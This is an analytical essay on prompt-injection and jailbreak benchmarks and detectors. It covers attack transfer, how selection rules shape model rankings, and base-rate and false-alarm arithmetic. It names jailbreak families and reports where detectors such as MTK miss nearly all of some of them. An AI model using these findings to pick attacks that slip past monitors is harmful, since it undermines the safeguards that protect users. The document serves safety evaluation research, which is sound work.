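Dziemian and colleagues broke the benchmark results down by source model and target model. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12% to 69% of the time, and were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on Opus 1% to 5% of the time. The 276 attacks from Qwen3 never worked on Opus, but they worked on the more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time.

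ART found the same pattern, and attacks from o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks. That may be true, but selecting for success would produce an asymmetry anyway. Suppose researchers try one pool of attacks on a robust model R and a weak model W. Write *r* and *w* for the shares of the pool that beat each model, and *j* for the share that beats both. Then

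transfer from R to W = j / r,

transfer from W to R = j / w,

and the first rate is w / r times the second. In the competition, attacks beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 17 times as often as Opus 4.5. With a common pool of attacks and those success rates, attacks found on Opus would transfer to Gemini 17 times as well as attacks found on Gemini transfer to Opus, whatever weaknesses they exploited.

The level of transfer is more informative than the asymmetry. If the weaknesses of Opus and Gemini were unrelated, attacks found on Opus would beat Gemini about 8.5% of the time, like any other attack. The actual rate was at least 44%. So attacks that beat Opus are much stronger than average on other models too. The transfer rates alone can't show whether these attacks exploit a fundamental flaw or are simply better written.

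The formula applies only roughly to the Arena, because contestants wrote attacks for particular models rather than trying one pool of attacks on every model. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate the measured transfer.

The attacks are also not independent. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single person worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks from Opus may therefore represent far fewer than 44 separate ideas, and other contestants might have found attacks that transfer less well.

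Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether robust models produce better attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) took 2,000 images and generated an altered version of each on every source model. The images altered on models trained to resist attacks were more effective against other models. The test used every altered image, so selecting for success can't explain that result. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers by robustness and found no consistent relation with how well attacks transferred from them, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 across nine attack methods. Both studies could be right, because the first compared defended models with ordinary ones and the second compared defended models with each other. Neither result necessarily applies to prompts written by people.

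### How the mix of source models affects rankings

A model's success rate on a benchmark is a weighted average of its rates on the attacks from each source. If a share *w* of the attacks comes from source *s*, and a share *T* of those succeed on the target, then

benchmark ASR over attempts = sum over all sources of w × T.

The weight each group of attacks gets in the overall score depends on how the organisers selected the attacks, and changing the weights can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, model X fails on 2% of attacks found on weak models and 40% of those found on strong ones, while model Y fails on 12% and 14%. X has the lower overall failure rate only if attacks found on weak models get more than about 72% of the weight.

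| Share of attacks from weak / strong models | Model X | Model Y | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 5.8% | 12.2% | X |
| 72% / 28% | 12.6% | 12.6% | neither |
| 50% / 50% | 21.0% | 13.0% | Y |

Neither the models nor the attacks change between the rows. Model X is safer against an attacker who uses whatever attacks are easy to find, but model Y is safer against one who has attacks that work on strong models.

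In the Arena benchmark, 30% of the attacks came from successful attempts against the six Claude, GPT and Grok models, and 70% from successful attempts against seven generally more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that attacks from less robust models dominate. Only 1.6% came from attempts against Opus 4.5. If the attacks from each of the 13 models had equal total weight, the success rate on Opus would be at least 4.6%, nearly twice the published 2.5%. Attacks collected against Opus itself would contribute at least 3.8 percentage points, and those collected against Sonnet at least 0.8.

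The weights depend on practical details as well as on robustness. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave of the competition and supplied 109 attacks. Three models can't process images, so they supplied no computer-use attacks. The organisers tested these models on 2,449 attacks instead of 2,679, so their benchmark rates cover a slightly different set of tasks from the other models' rates.

A model's result can also depend on how many attacks came from the same developer's other models. In the ART results, models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses. In the Arena benchmark, 587 attacks (22%) came from Amazon's two Nova models, so some of Nova 1 Premier's 51% may be due to the number of attacks that came from it and its successor.

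The ART benchmark weights most models roughly equally, because most supplied close to the same number of attacks. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it doesn't match the mix any real attacker would use. Publishing a separate rate for each source, as Dziemian and colleagues do in their transfer results, lets readers apply their own weights.

### Do different selection rules give different rankings?

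Bazinska and colleagues tested this directly. They rebuilt b3 with four other selection rules and compared the resulting rankings with the original:

- a larger set, with 21 attacks per version of each scenario instead of 7;
- a set stratified by source model, with one attack from each of the seven models for every version;
- the original set, but without counting a model's results on attacks found on that model;
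- a weaker set, made by first removing every attack that scored above 0.75 on any model when rerun.

The ranking stayed mostly the same after each change, and leaving out each model's own attacks did not alter it at all. Attack quality affected it most. On average, models that players had attacked in the game scored similarly to models they had not attacked, so the game does not seem to have put its seven models at a clear disadvantage.

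This is good evidence that success-filtered benchmarks can rank models fairly consistently. The weaker set is an especially useful test because its attacks apparently succeeded in the game but not when rerun, and they still produced a similar ranking. The stability also makes sense because an attack needed a high average over seven models to enter b3, so attacks that work on only one type of model were unlikely to get in, whichever model they came from. The Arena did not require attacks to work on more than one model, so its results may depend more on the mix of sources.

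For two further checks, Bazinska and colleagues wrote ten new scenarios, had GPT-4.1 adapt the attacks to them, and then had it adapt those attacks back to the original scenarios. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.75 and 0.57 with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers note that about 97% and 90% of random rankings would correlate less closely with the original.

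Those percentages fit a ranking of seven models, but b3 tested 34. With 34 models, fewer than one random ranking in a thousand would reach even 0.57. The checks on attack selection appear in the same chart, next to the same random rankings, so they probably cover seven models as well. If so, they provide little evidence about the order of the other 27. All four alternative sets also draw on the 10,935 recorded successes, so none of them shows how the models would rank on all 194,331 attacks.

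Agreement between separate benchmarks is stronger evidence. With reasoning enabled, two Claude 4.5 models scored as the most secure in b3, while Grok 4 had a vulnerability score of 0.20, GPT-5 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.36. The Claude models were also the most robust in the Arena benchmark, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro further behind. The two teams used different scenarios, contestants and selection rules. The two benchmarks agree less on small differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked as more secure than Sonnet 4.5 in b3, but Arena contestants broke Haiku in 1.3% of chats and Sonnet in 1.0%.

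The benchmarks also give different results on whether reasoning before answering makes a model more secure. Reasoning helped most models in b3, but in ART it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In the Arena benchmark, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. That comparison probably understates the benefit, because 211 of the attacks were included because they had succeeded against the version with reasoning.

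### Comparing models and estimating real risk

A set of attacks that worked is well suited to a comparative stress test, in which every model faces the same difficult attacks with the same number of tries. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of different models. A random sample of all attempts would work poorly for this, since attacks failed in about 199 of every 200 chats with Opus 4.5, and most of the test would show no difference between strong models.

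Companies and commentators now use prompt injection benchmarks in this way. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection called IPI. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, discusses earlier results on IPI:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
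| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, but the size of the gap changes with the number of attempts. Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on a single attempt and ten times as vulnerable within 15 attempts. A claim that one model is "ten times safer" should include the number of attempts, and it applies only to the attacks in that benchmark.

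Researchers who download the public attack files get a different selection again. To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen3 and failed against every closed model in the competition. Anyone who uses that file to compare Qwen3 with one of those closed models will find the closed model almost perfectly safe, because the file leaves out every attack that worked on it. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their strongest attacks, so a new defence will face an easier test on the public b3 file than on the full benchmark. The ART team keeps its attacks private and runs its own leaderboard. These precautions are reasonable, but researchers who use a public file should report what the organisers removed from it.

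None of the three benchmarks measures how often attackers compromise agents in everyday use. For an agent that reads web pages, the rate of compromise per page is

share of pages containing an attack × chance that such an attack succeeds.

A benchmark doesn't measure how often pages contain attacks. It measures how often attacks succeed, but only for its own mix of attacks and under conditions that may differ from real use. Contestants in the Arena knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked providers to turn off the filters that normally protect their models. If one page in 100,000 contained an attack (an invented figure), the benchmark's 2.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 would mean one compromise per 4 million pages, and the competition's 0.5% would mean one per 20 million. Real attackers might succeed more often than either rate, for example by reusing one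 reliable attack on thousands of pages, or much less often if they know little about the agents that will read those pages.

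## Detection rates and false alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that monitors requests to a model can miss attacks, and it can flag ordinary requests by mistake. Three different numbers describe the missed attacks. Take 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed, and a detector that flags 60 of the successes and 855 of the 900 failures. (The numbers are invented.)

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
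|---|---|---|
| TPR over all attempts | 915 / 1,000 | 91.5% |
| TPR over successful attempts | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Undetected successes per million requests, if one request in 10,000 is an attack | 100 attacks × 10% × 40% | 4 |

Many papers call the TPR "recall". If the detector blocks prompts before the model answers, a success here means an attempt that would have succeeded without the detector.

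With *a* for the share of attempts that succeed and *q* for the share of requests that are attacks, the general formulas are

TPR over all attempts = a × TPR over successes + (1 − a) × TPR over failures,

undetected successes per million requests = 1,000,000 × q × a × (1 − TPR over successes).

On a well-defended model most attempts fail, so the failures largely determine the TPR over all attempts. If 1% of attempts succeed, a detector that flags 95% of the failures and none of the successes has a TPR of 94%. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A rival detector that flags 90 of the 100 successes and 600 of the 900 failures has a TPR of 69% over all attempts, but it lets through one success per million requests instead of four.

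### Counting attempts or successes

The argument for computing TPR over successful attacks is that those are the attacks that do harm. When a detector misses an attack that the model then refuses, the attacker gets nothing. A developer who tunes a detector to raise its TPR over all attempts may end up with one that mostly catches attacks the model would have refused anyway.

But whether an attack succeeds depends on the model, the random sampling of its response and the grader, as well as the prompt. If a company updates its model, the detector's TPR over successes can change even if the detector and the attacks stay the same. A TPR over attempts is easier to reproduce because it only requires deciding which prompts are attacks.

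Failed attempts also help a company find attackers. In the example, someone who fails twice before succeeding has a 99.75% chance of triggering an alarm on at least one failure, if the detector's misses are independent. The company can then review the account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites attacks that span many requests as one reason for keeping traffic for 30 days. This advantage disappears if the attacker develops the attack on another model and sends only the finished version, because the company then sees no failures and has a 60% chance of catching the attack.

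The TPR over successes is therefore the better measure for a filter that judges each request separately, and the TPR over attempts is more useful for a system that investigates accounts. Publishing the counts for successes and failures separately lets readers calculate either rate.

### Detectors that catch mostly failed attacks

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a real detector that is much worse at catching successful attacks than failed ones. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plain and inside a jailbreak wrapper, which is text placed around a request to get it past the model's refusals. Because the harmless requests were wrapped too, a detector couldn't score well just by recognising wrappers.

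The researchers' method, Active Attention Probing, inserts a short marker at a fixed place in the prompt and measures how much weight the marker gets when the model reaches the end of the prompt. A classifier trained on harmful and safe requests turns these measurements into a harmfulness score. Because the marker's position is fixed, a wrapper can't change where the researchers take the measurement. They generated all the responses without the marker.

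On Llama-3.1-8B, wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response from 5% to 27%. The score's AUROC (area under the ROC curve) fell from 0.936 to 0.803, so a random harmful request still scored above a random harmless one about 80% of the time. But among the wrapped harmful requests, a successful attack scored above a failed one only 22% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance.

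They then set a threshold to flag about 5% or 10% of harmless prompts. The counts follow from the published percentages:

| Intended false positive rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | All attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 35% |
| 10% | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 67% |

The filter still helps. At the 5% setting, it cut successes from 27 to 23, about 2.6 times the reduction that random blocking would achieve with the same number of false alarms.

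The reversal is clearest on Llama. On Mistral, which answered 68% of the harmful requests even without a wrapper, the scores were close to chance. Across 23 combinations of models, attacks and graders, 12 results were clearly below chance and none were clearly above it. But the combinations share so many requests that Luo and colleagues estimate they amount to only about 2.5 independent tests. Automated graders assigned all the success labels. A second grader accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the score ranked those 14 just as badly. These results are good evidence that a harmfulness score can't stand in for a prediction of success, but weaker evidence that it usually ranks attacks in reverse.

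One proposed explanation is that a jailbreak works by making a request look less harmful to the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, examined this idea by measuring the model's internal signs of harmfulness on a curated set of successful jailbreaks. Successes alone can show that the signs are weak, but not whether they are stronger in jailbreaks that fail. Luo and colleagues compared successful and failed jailbreaks, but their results complicate the explanation because plain harmful requests showed the same reversal. This may be because mildly harmful requests look safer and also get more answers. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the relation remained after the researchers adjusted for each request's plain score, its plain result and the type of wrapper.

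The model's internal numbers do contain information about whether an attack succeeds. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on success labels instead of harmfulness labels, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped requests and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts. Those labels describe what one model did, so a company would probably need new ones for each model it protects.

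### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's precision, like a grader's, depends on how common the real cases are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. A million requests contain 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary requests. Precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so more than 99% of the alarms are false.

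On a test set that is half attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%. The table keeps the TPR at 90% throughout:

| Share of requests that are attacks | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Raising the TPR to 100% would hardly help, because at an FPR of 1%, precision on the bottom row would still be only 1%.

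Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even with perfect detection, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would make only 66% of alarms real. At the same FPR, a TPR of 70% would lower that to 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be real.

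Axelsson concluded that such a system needs an FPR below 1 in 100,000, because an operator who sees mostly false alarms will start to ignore all alarms. Axelsson assumed the intrusion rate and took the evidence about operators from power stations and factories, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The required FPR also depends on what an alarm triggers. An AI company can accept low precision at an early stage of filtering if an alarm only triggers a second automated check, which may cost very little compared with a human investigation.

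Another way to reduce false alarms when attacks are rare is to wait for repeated alarms before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attacks, and the detector has the same 90% TPR and 1% FPR as before. If errors are independent, an account whose first two requests both trigger alarms has a 45% chance of belonging to an attacker. If the third request also triggers one, the chance rises to 99%. In practice, the chances are lower because false alarms cluster on certain accounts, such as that of a biology teacher who asks harmless questions about pathogens all afternoon.

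A set of only successful attacks can't provide the base rate these calculations need, which is the share of requests that are attacks. Two companies could each save 100 successful attacks, one from 1,000 attacks in ten million requests and the other from 100,000 attacks in 200,000 requests. Their files could be identical, even though attacks make up 0.01% of requests at the first company and 50% at the second, and succeed 10% of the time at the first and 0.1% at the second. Keeping the failed attacks would reveal the success rates but not the base rate. Estimating the base rate requires a sample of real traffic that includes ordinary requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain one attack on average.

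### False alarms on real users' prompts

The FPR in these calculations has to come from the kind of requests that people really send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens when it comes from tidier prompts. They ran four detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from twelve families of published jailbreaks. All four detectors use a model's internal computations:

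- MTK, the method from *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tracks through the model's layers whether a prompt is closer to known harmful or known harmless prompts.
- GradSafe compares the model's gradients on a prompt with its gradients on safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states.
- A linear probe learns to separate the harmful and harmless prompts in MTK's reference data.

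Each detector gives a prompt a score, and the researchers used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set a threshold that about 5% of harmless prompts would exceed. MTK's FPR was close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The detectors included a perplexity filter that the researchers ran for comparison.

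A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone should rarely push the FPR above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave MTK fewer false alarms, so the type of prompt matters more than the number. For MTK and the probe, this is partly because their reference data include other Dolly prompts, which makes new Dolly prompts look especially harmless. The paper that introduced MTK describes setting its threshold on ToxicChat, so the Dolly result doesn't refute that paper's figures.

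The Dolly threshold that caused the extra false alarms also made detection look better. On Llama-2, setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat instead lowered the FPR from 23.6% to 5.4%, but it also lowered the average TPR over the twelve families from 96.5% to 57.0%.

### High AUROC, low detection

The corrected threshold exposed large differences between attack families. These are some of MTK's results:

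| Attack family | Model | AUROC | TPR at an intended FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved templates) | Llama-2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA (template plus a string of characters) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost no attacks at a given threshold, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds. If every attack scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts would miss every attack. SAA on Llama-2 is close to this case. Its TPR jumped from 11.4% to 100% when the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is a difference of 11 of the 500 harmless prompts in the test. The miss on Llama-3 depends less on the exact threshold.

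Lowering the intended FPR to 1% made detection much worse. These are the averages over the twelve families on Llama-3:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% | TPR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK had the highest AUROC but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe at the stricter setting. The probe's 41.6% average was the highest of any of the four detectors on any model. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect for Llama-3 themselves, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the original methods. The perplexity filter was weak overall but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at 1%, which is a good reason to combine it with an internal detector.

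### Changing the reference data

MTK needs 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 50 random seeds, each selecting different reference data. The average AUROC changed little, but MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. It covered the same range when they changed only the reference prompts and kept the test prompts fixed.

The seeds in MTK's published code had the highest average AUROC of the 50 runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Randomly chosen seeds would almost never rank this high, but Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen. A single published run can therefore score much higher than a typical one.

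To test cause and effect, they replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged over three sets of reference data:

| Model | SAA TPR, control | SAA TPR, SAA-style prompts added | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-style prompts added |
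|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The change closed the gap on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but performance on the other eleven families fell by about six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, it worsened nearly every result. A developer who adds successful attacks to a detector's reference data therefore needs to retest it on the other attacks.

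Three badly formatted entries in the reference data often appeared close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA, but the badly formatted entries had little to do with the low TPR at 5%.

### Why *Beyond AUROC* counts attack prompts

All these TPRs are calculated over attack prompts, whether or not the attack worked. Tehabsim and colleagues also used automated graders to estimate harm, but when they read 40 responses that the HarmBench classifier had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 20%. They put the harm estimates in their supplementary files and based their conclusions on prompts.

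The decision is sensible because, if they had kept only the attacks that the classifier marked as successful, most of the "successes" might have been responses that nobody could use, and a detector would have lost credit for missing them. The audit and the classifier used different standards, so the audit doesn't mean that the classifier was wrong 37 times by its own criteria.

But counting prompts doesn't measure how much harm they cause. To check that the weakness on SAA wasn't specific to one request, the researchers combined existing SAA strings with 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts on Llama-3. The researchers hadn't adapted the strings to the new requests, so many of the prompts may not work as jailbreaks. The 99.3% that MTK missed could produce hundreds of harmful responses or hardly any.

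### Flag rates in production

AI companies have published some figures from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million.

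The flag rate mixes real attacks with false alarms:

flag rate = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR.

One equation can't determine three unknowns, but it limits their possible values. If none of the 500 flagged queries were attacks, the FPR would be 0.05%. If all of them were, the FPR would be zero, and a TPR of 90% would imply about 556 attacks per million queries. If there are 100 attacks per million, as assumed earlier, the same TPR means 90 of the 500 alarms would be real, a precision of 18%. A test set of 500 prompts, like the ones in *Beyond AUROC*, is far too small to check an FPR this low, because a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.2%.

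Even when a threshold is set on real users' prompts, the flag rate can differ in production. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but in production they flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. In this case the error favoured users, because the systems flagged less than intended.

When Anthropic announced the original 2025 version of the classifiers, it reported that they cut the success rate of advanced jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% without a statistically significant rise in refusals on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues give that version's refusal rate on production traffic as 0.38%, or 3,800 refusals per million queries. At that scale, a difference too small to detect in a sample can affect many users.

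Other published rates count different things:

| System | Published rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++, probe | 5.5% | Traffic sent for a second check |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, full system | 0.05% | Queries flagged |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggers |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, harassment | 0.0466% | Outputs that break the policy |

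A per-session rate looks higher than a per-query rate because safeguards have several chances to trigger in a session. If every session had 20 queries (an invented figure) and each query had an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a safeguard, 5% of sessions would be affected.

Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic calls these a "safety margin": they are probably benign but too close to dangerous ones, so a flag doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks the user is an attacker. At launch, the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a narrower classifier then reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. If the new boundary is right, most of the earlier flags were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to answer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer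 interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the new model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Flag rates can therefore fall sharply without any change in the number of attacks.

The GPT-5.4 figure measures the model's responses. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations representative of recent traffic, had the new model write the last response, and labelled the results automatically. It estimates that 99.9534% of outputs comply with the harassment policy before any other safeguard acts, which leaves 466 violations per million. A grader with an FPR of 0.05% could flag that many compliant outputs by mistake. The card also reports results on deliberately difficult conversations, but OpenAI warns that those error rates don't represent average traffic.

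None of these rates gives the number of undetected successes. The closest published evidence comes from paid attackers. In about 198,000 attempts on the full Constitutional Classifiers++ system, they found one attack that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. That is about 5 per million attempts, compared with about 19 per million for Anthropic's implementation of the previous design. One discovery is too few for a firm comparison, because at the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four such attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. An attack that got a single dangerous answer wouldn't count, so the number of harmful responses could be much higher.

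## Whether results carry over to new attacks and new models

A developer who tests a detector on last year's attacks usually wants to know how well it will detect next year's, often while protecting a newer model. Training or testing only on attacks that succeeded against one model makes that performance harder to predict. This selection changes the proportions of different kinds of attack in the data, and it can make unrelated traits of an attack look connected.

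### How selection changes the mix of attacks

If a family of attacks makes up a share *w* of all attempts and succeeds at a rate *a*, its share of the successes is

w × a / (sum of w × a over all families).

A family that works twice as often as average therefore takes up twice as much of the filtered set as of the full one. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, published the figures needed to see how large the shift can be. They sent 300 harmful requests to each of five open models, once plainly and once with each of 35 attack methods, which makes 10,800 attempts per model. They kept the failures as well as the successes, with the HarmBench classifier as the grader. Each method supplied 2.8% of the attempts. The last column follows from the published rates:

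| Model | ASR over all attempts | Most successful method | Its ASR | Its share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.6% | Fake encyclopedia article | 35% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | Dev Mode v2 (a persona) | 40% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | Prefix injection | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | Prefix injection | over 60% | over 13% |
| Ministral-8B | 35.9% | AIM (a persona) | over 90% | about 7% or more |

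Dev Mode v2 would be the largest group in a set of successful attacks on Llama-3.1, but it was among the ten weakest methods on Gemma. Detectors can catch nearly all of one attack family and almost none of another, so two teams could test the same detector on successful attacks from these two models and get quite different scores.

Keeping only successful attacks removes every example of a method that never works. Requests encoded in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, had among the lowest success rates on all five models, probably in part because small models can't decode them reliably. A more capable model might decode them, but a detector built only from the small models' successes would be based on few or no Base64 examples.

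### Checking one paper for a success filter

A reader can't always tell whether a test set contains only successful attacks. In the test files for MTK, the detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, one attack family has 42 prompts for one model and 500 for each of the others. A success filter would produce this gap if the attack seldom worked on that model. But *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* mentions no such filter and describes a random sample of 500 jailbreak prompts for each attack category. Rookie143's *MTK*, the paper's code repository, has a separate test folder for each model, so the prompts can differ between models, but its instructions give no prompt counts or selection rule. The gap could also come from attack software that failed on most requests or from an incomplete upload. The paper therefore doesn't explain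 the gap or support a claim that the attacks were filtered by success.

The paper calculates the share of attacks that both work and escape detection as ASR × (1 − TPR), which is correct only if the TPR is measured on successful attacks. In the adaptive test that the paper treats as the strongest, on Llama-2, this share was 17%. If MTK's TPR of 76% in that test covers all attempts, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

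The authors state that they tested MTK on harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake, and kept only those that the model didn't refuse. They argue that a detector that reads the model's internal numbers can't be expected to let through a prompt that the model treats as harmful. This is reasonable for a single model, since a user whose request would be refused anyway loses little from a false alarm. But MTK's false positive rate of 2% on these prompts applies only to those that this model accepts. If a later version refuses less, the detector will face harmless prompts that the test left out.

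### An earlier debate about test sets chosen to defeat a model

Some language-understanding researchers did something similar when their benchmarks became too easy. They kept only the questions that a chosen model got wrong, or asked people to write questions that would fool it. Bowman and Dahl objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that this removes from the test whatever the chosen model does well, even when the task requires it. The harder test may then no longer measure the ability that researchers care about.

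In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to filter test questions. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change depending on which model did the filtering. Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. Jailbreak sets filtered for success have a similar weakness, because they include attacks that the grader wrongly marked as successful.

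In a later study, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace and colleagues (2022) had people write questions over 20 rounds to fool a model that kept improving. Models trained on these questions made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary questions. This supports training on such questions, provided the model being attacked changes between rounds. They measured the benefit on a separate test set, so the result doesn't address the objection to using such questions as the test.

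### Collider bias

Selecting successes can also create an association between two traits that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose an attack succeeds if it is well disguised or if its request is mild, and each of these is independently true half the time. Out of 400 attempts (the numbers are invented):

| Request | Disguised | Plain | Share disguised, all attempts | Share disguised, successes only |
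|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 succeed | 100 fail | 50% | 100% |
| Mild | 100 succeed | 100 succeed | 50% | 50% |

Among the 300 successes, every severe request is disguised, but only half of the mild ones are. This makes severe requests look more likely to be disguised, although attackers in this example disguise both kinds equally often. The undisguised severe requests all failed, so the filter removed them. Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and selecting cases by it can make those two appear related. Here the collider is success, which disguise and mildness both influence.

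A classifier trained on these successes to estimate severity could learn that a plainly worded request is always mild. That rule is true in the filtered set, so it would cause no errors there. If the company then released a model that also answered plain severe requests, the classifier would rate 100 of the most harmful successes as mild. Similarly, a detector that flagged only disguised requests would catch all the severe attacks in the filtered set but only half of the severe attacks that people tried.

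The size of the bias depends on how the two causes combine. Suppose instead that disguise triples the chance of success for any request, and that mild requests succeed twice as often as severe ones:

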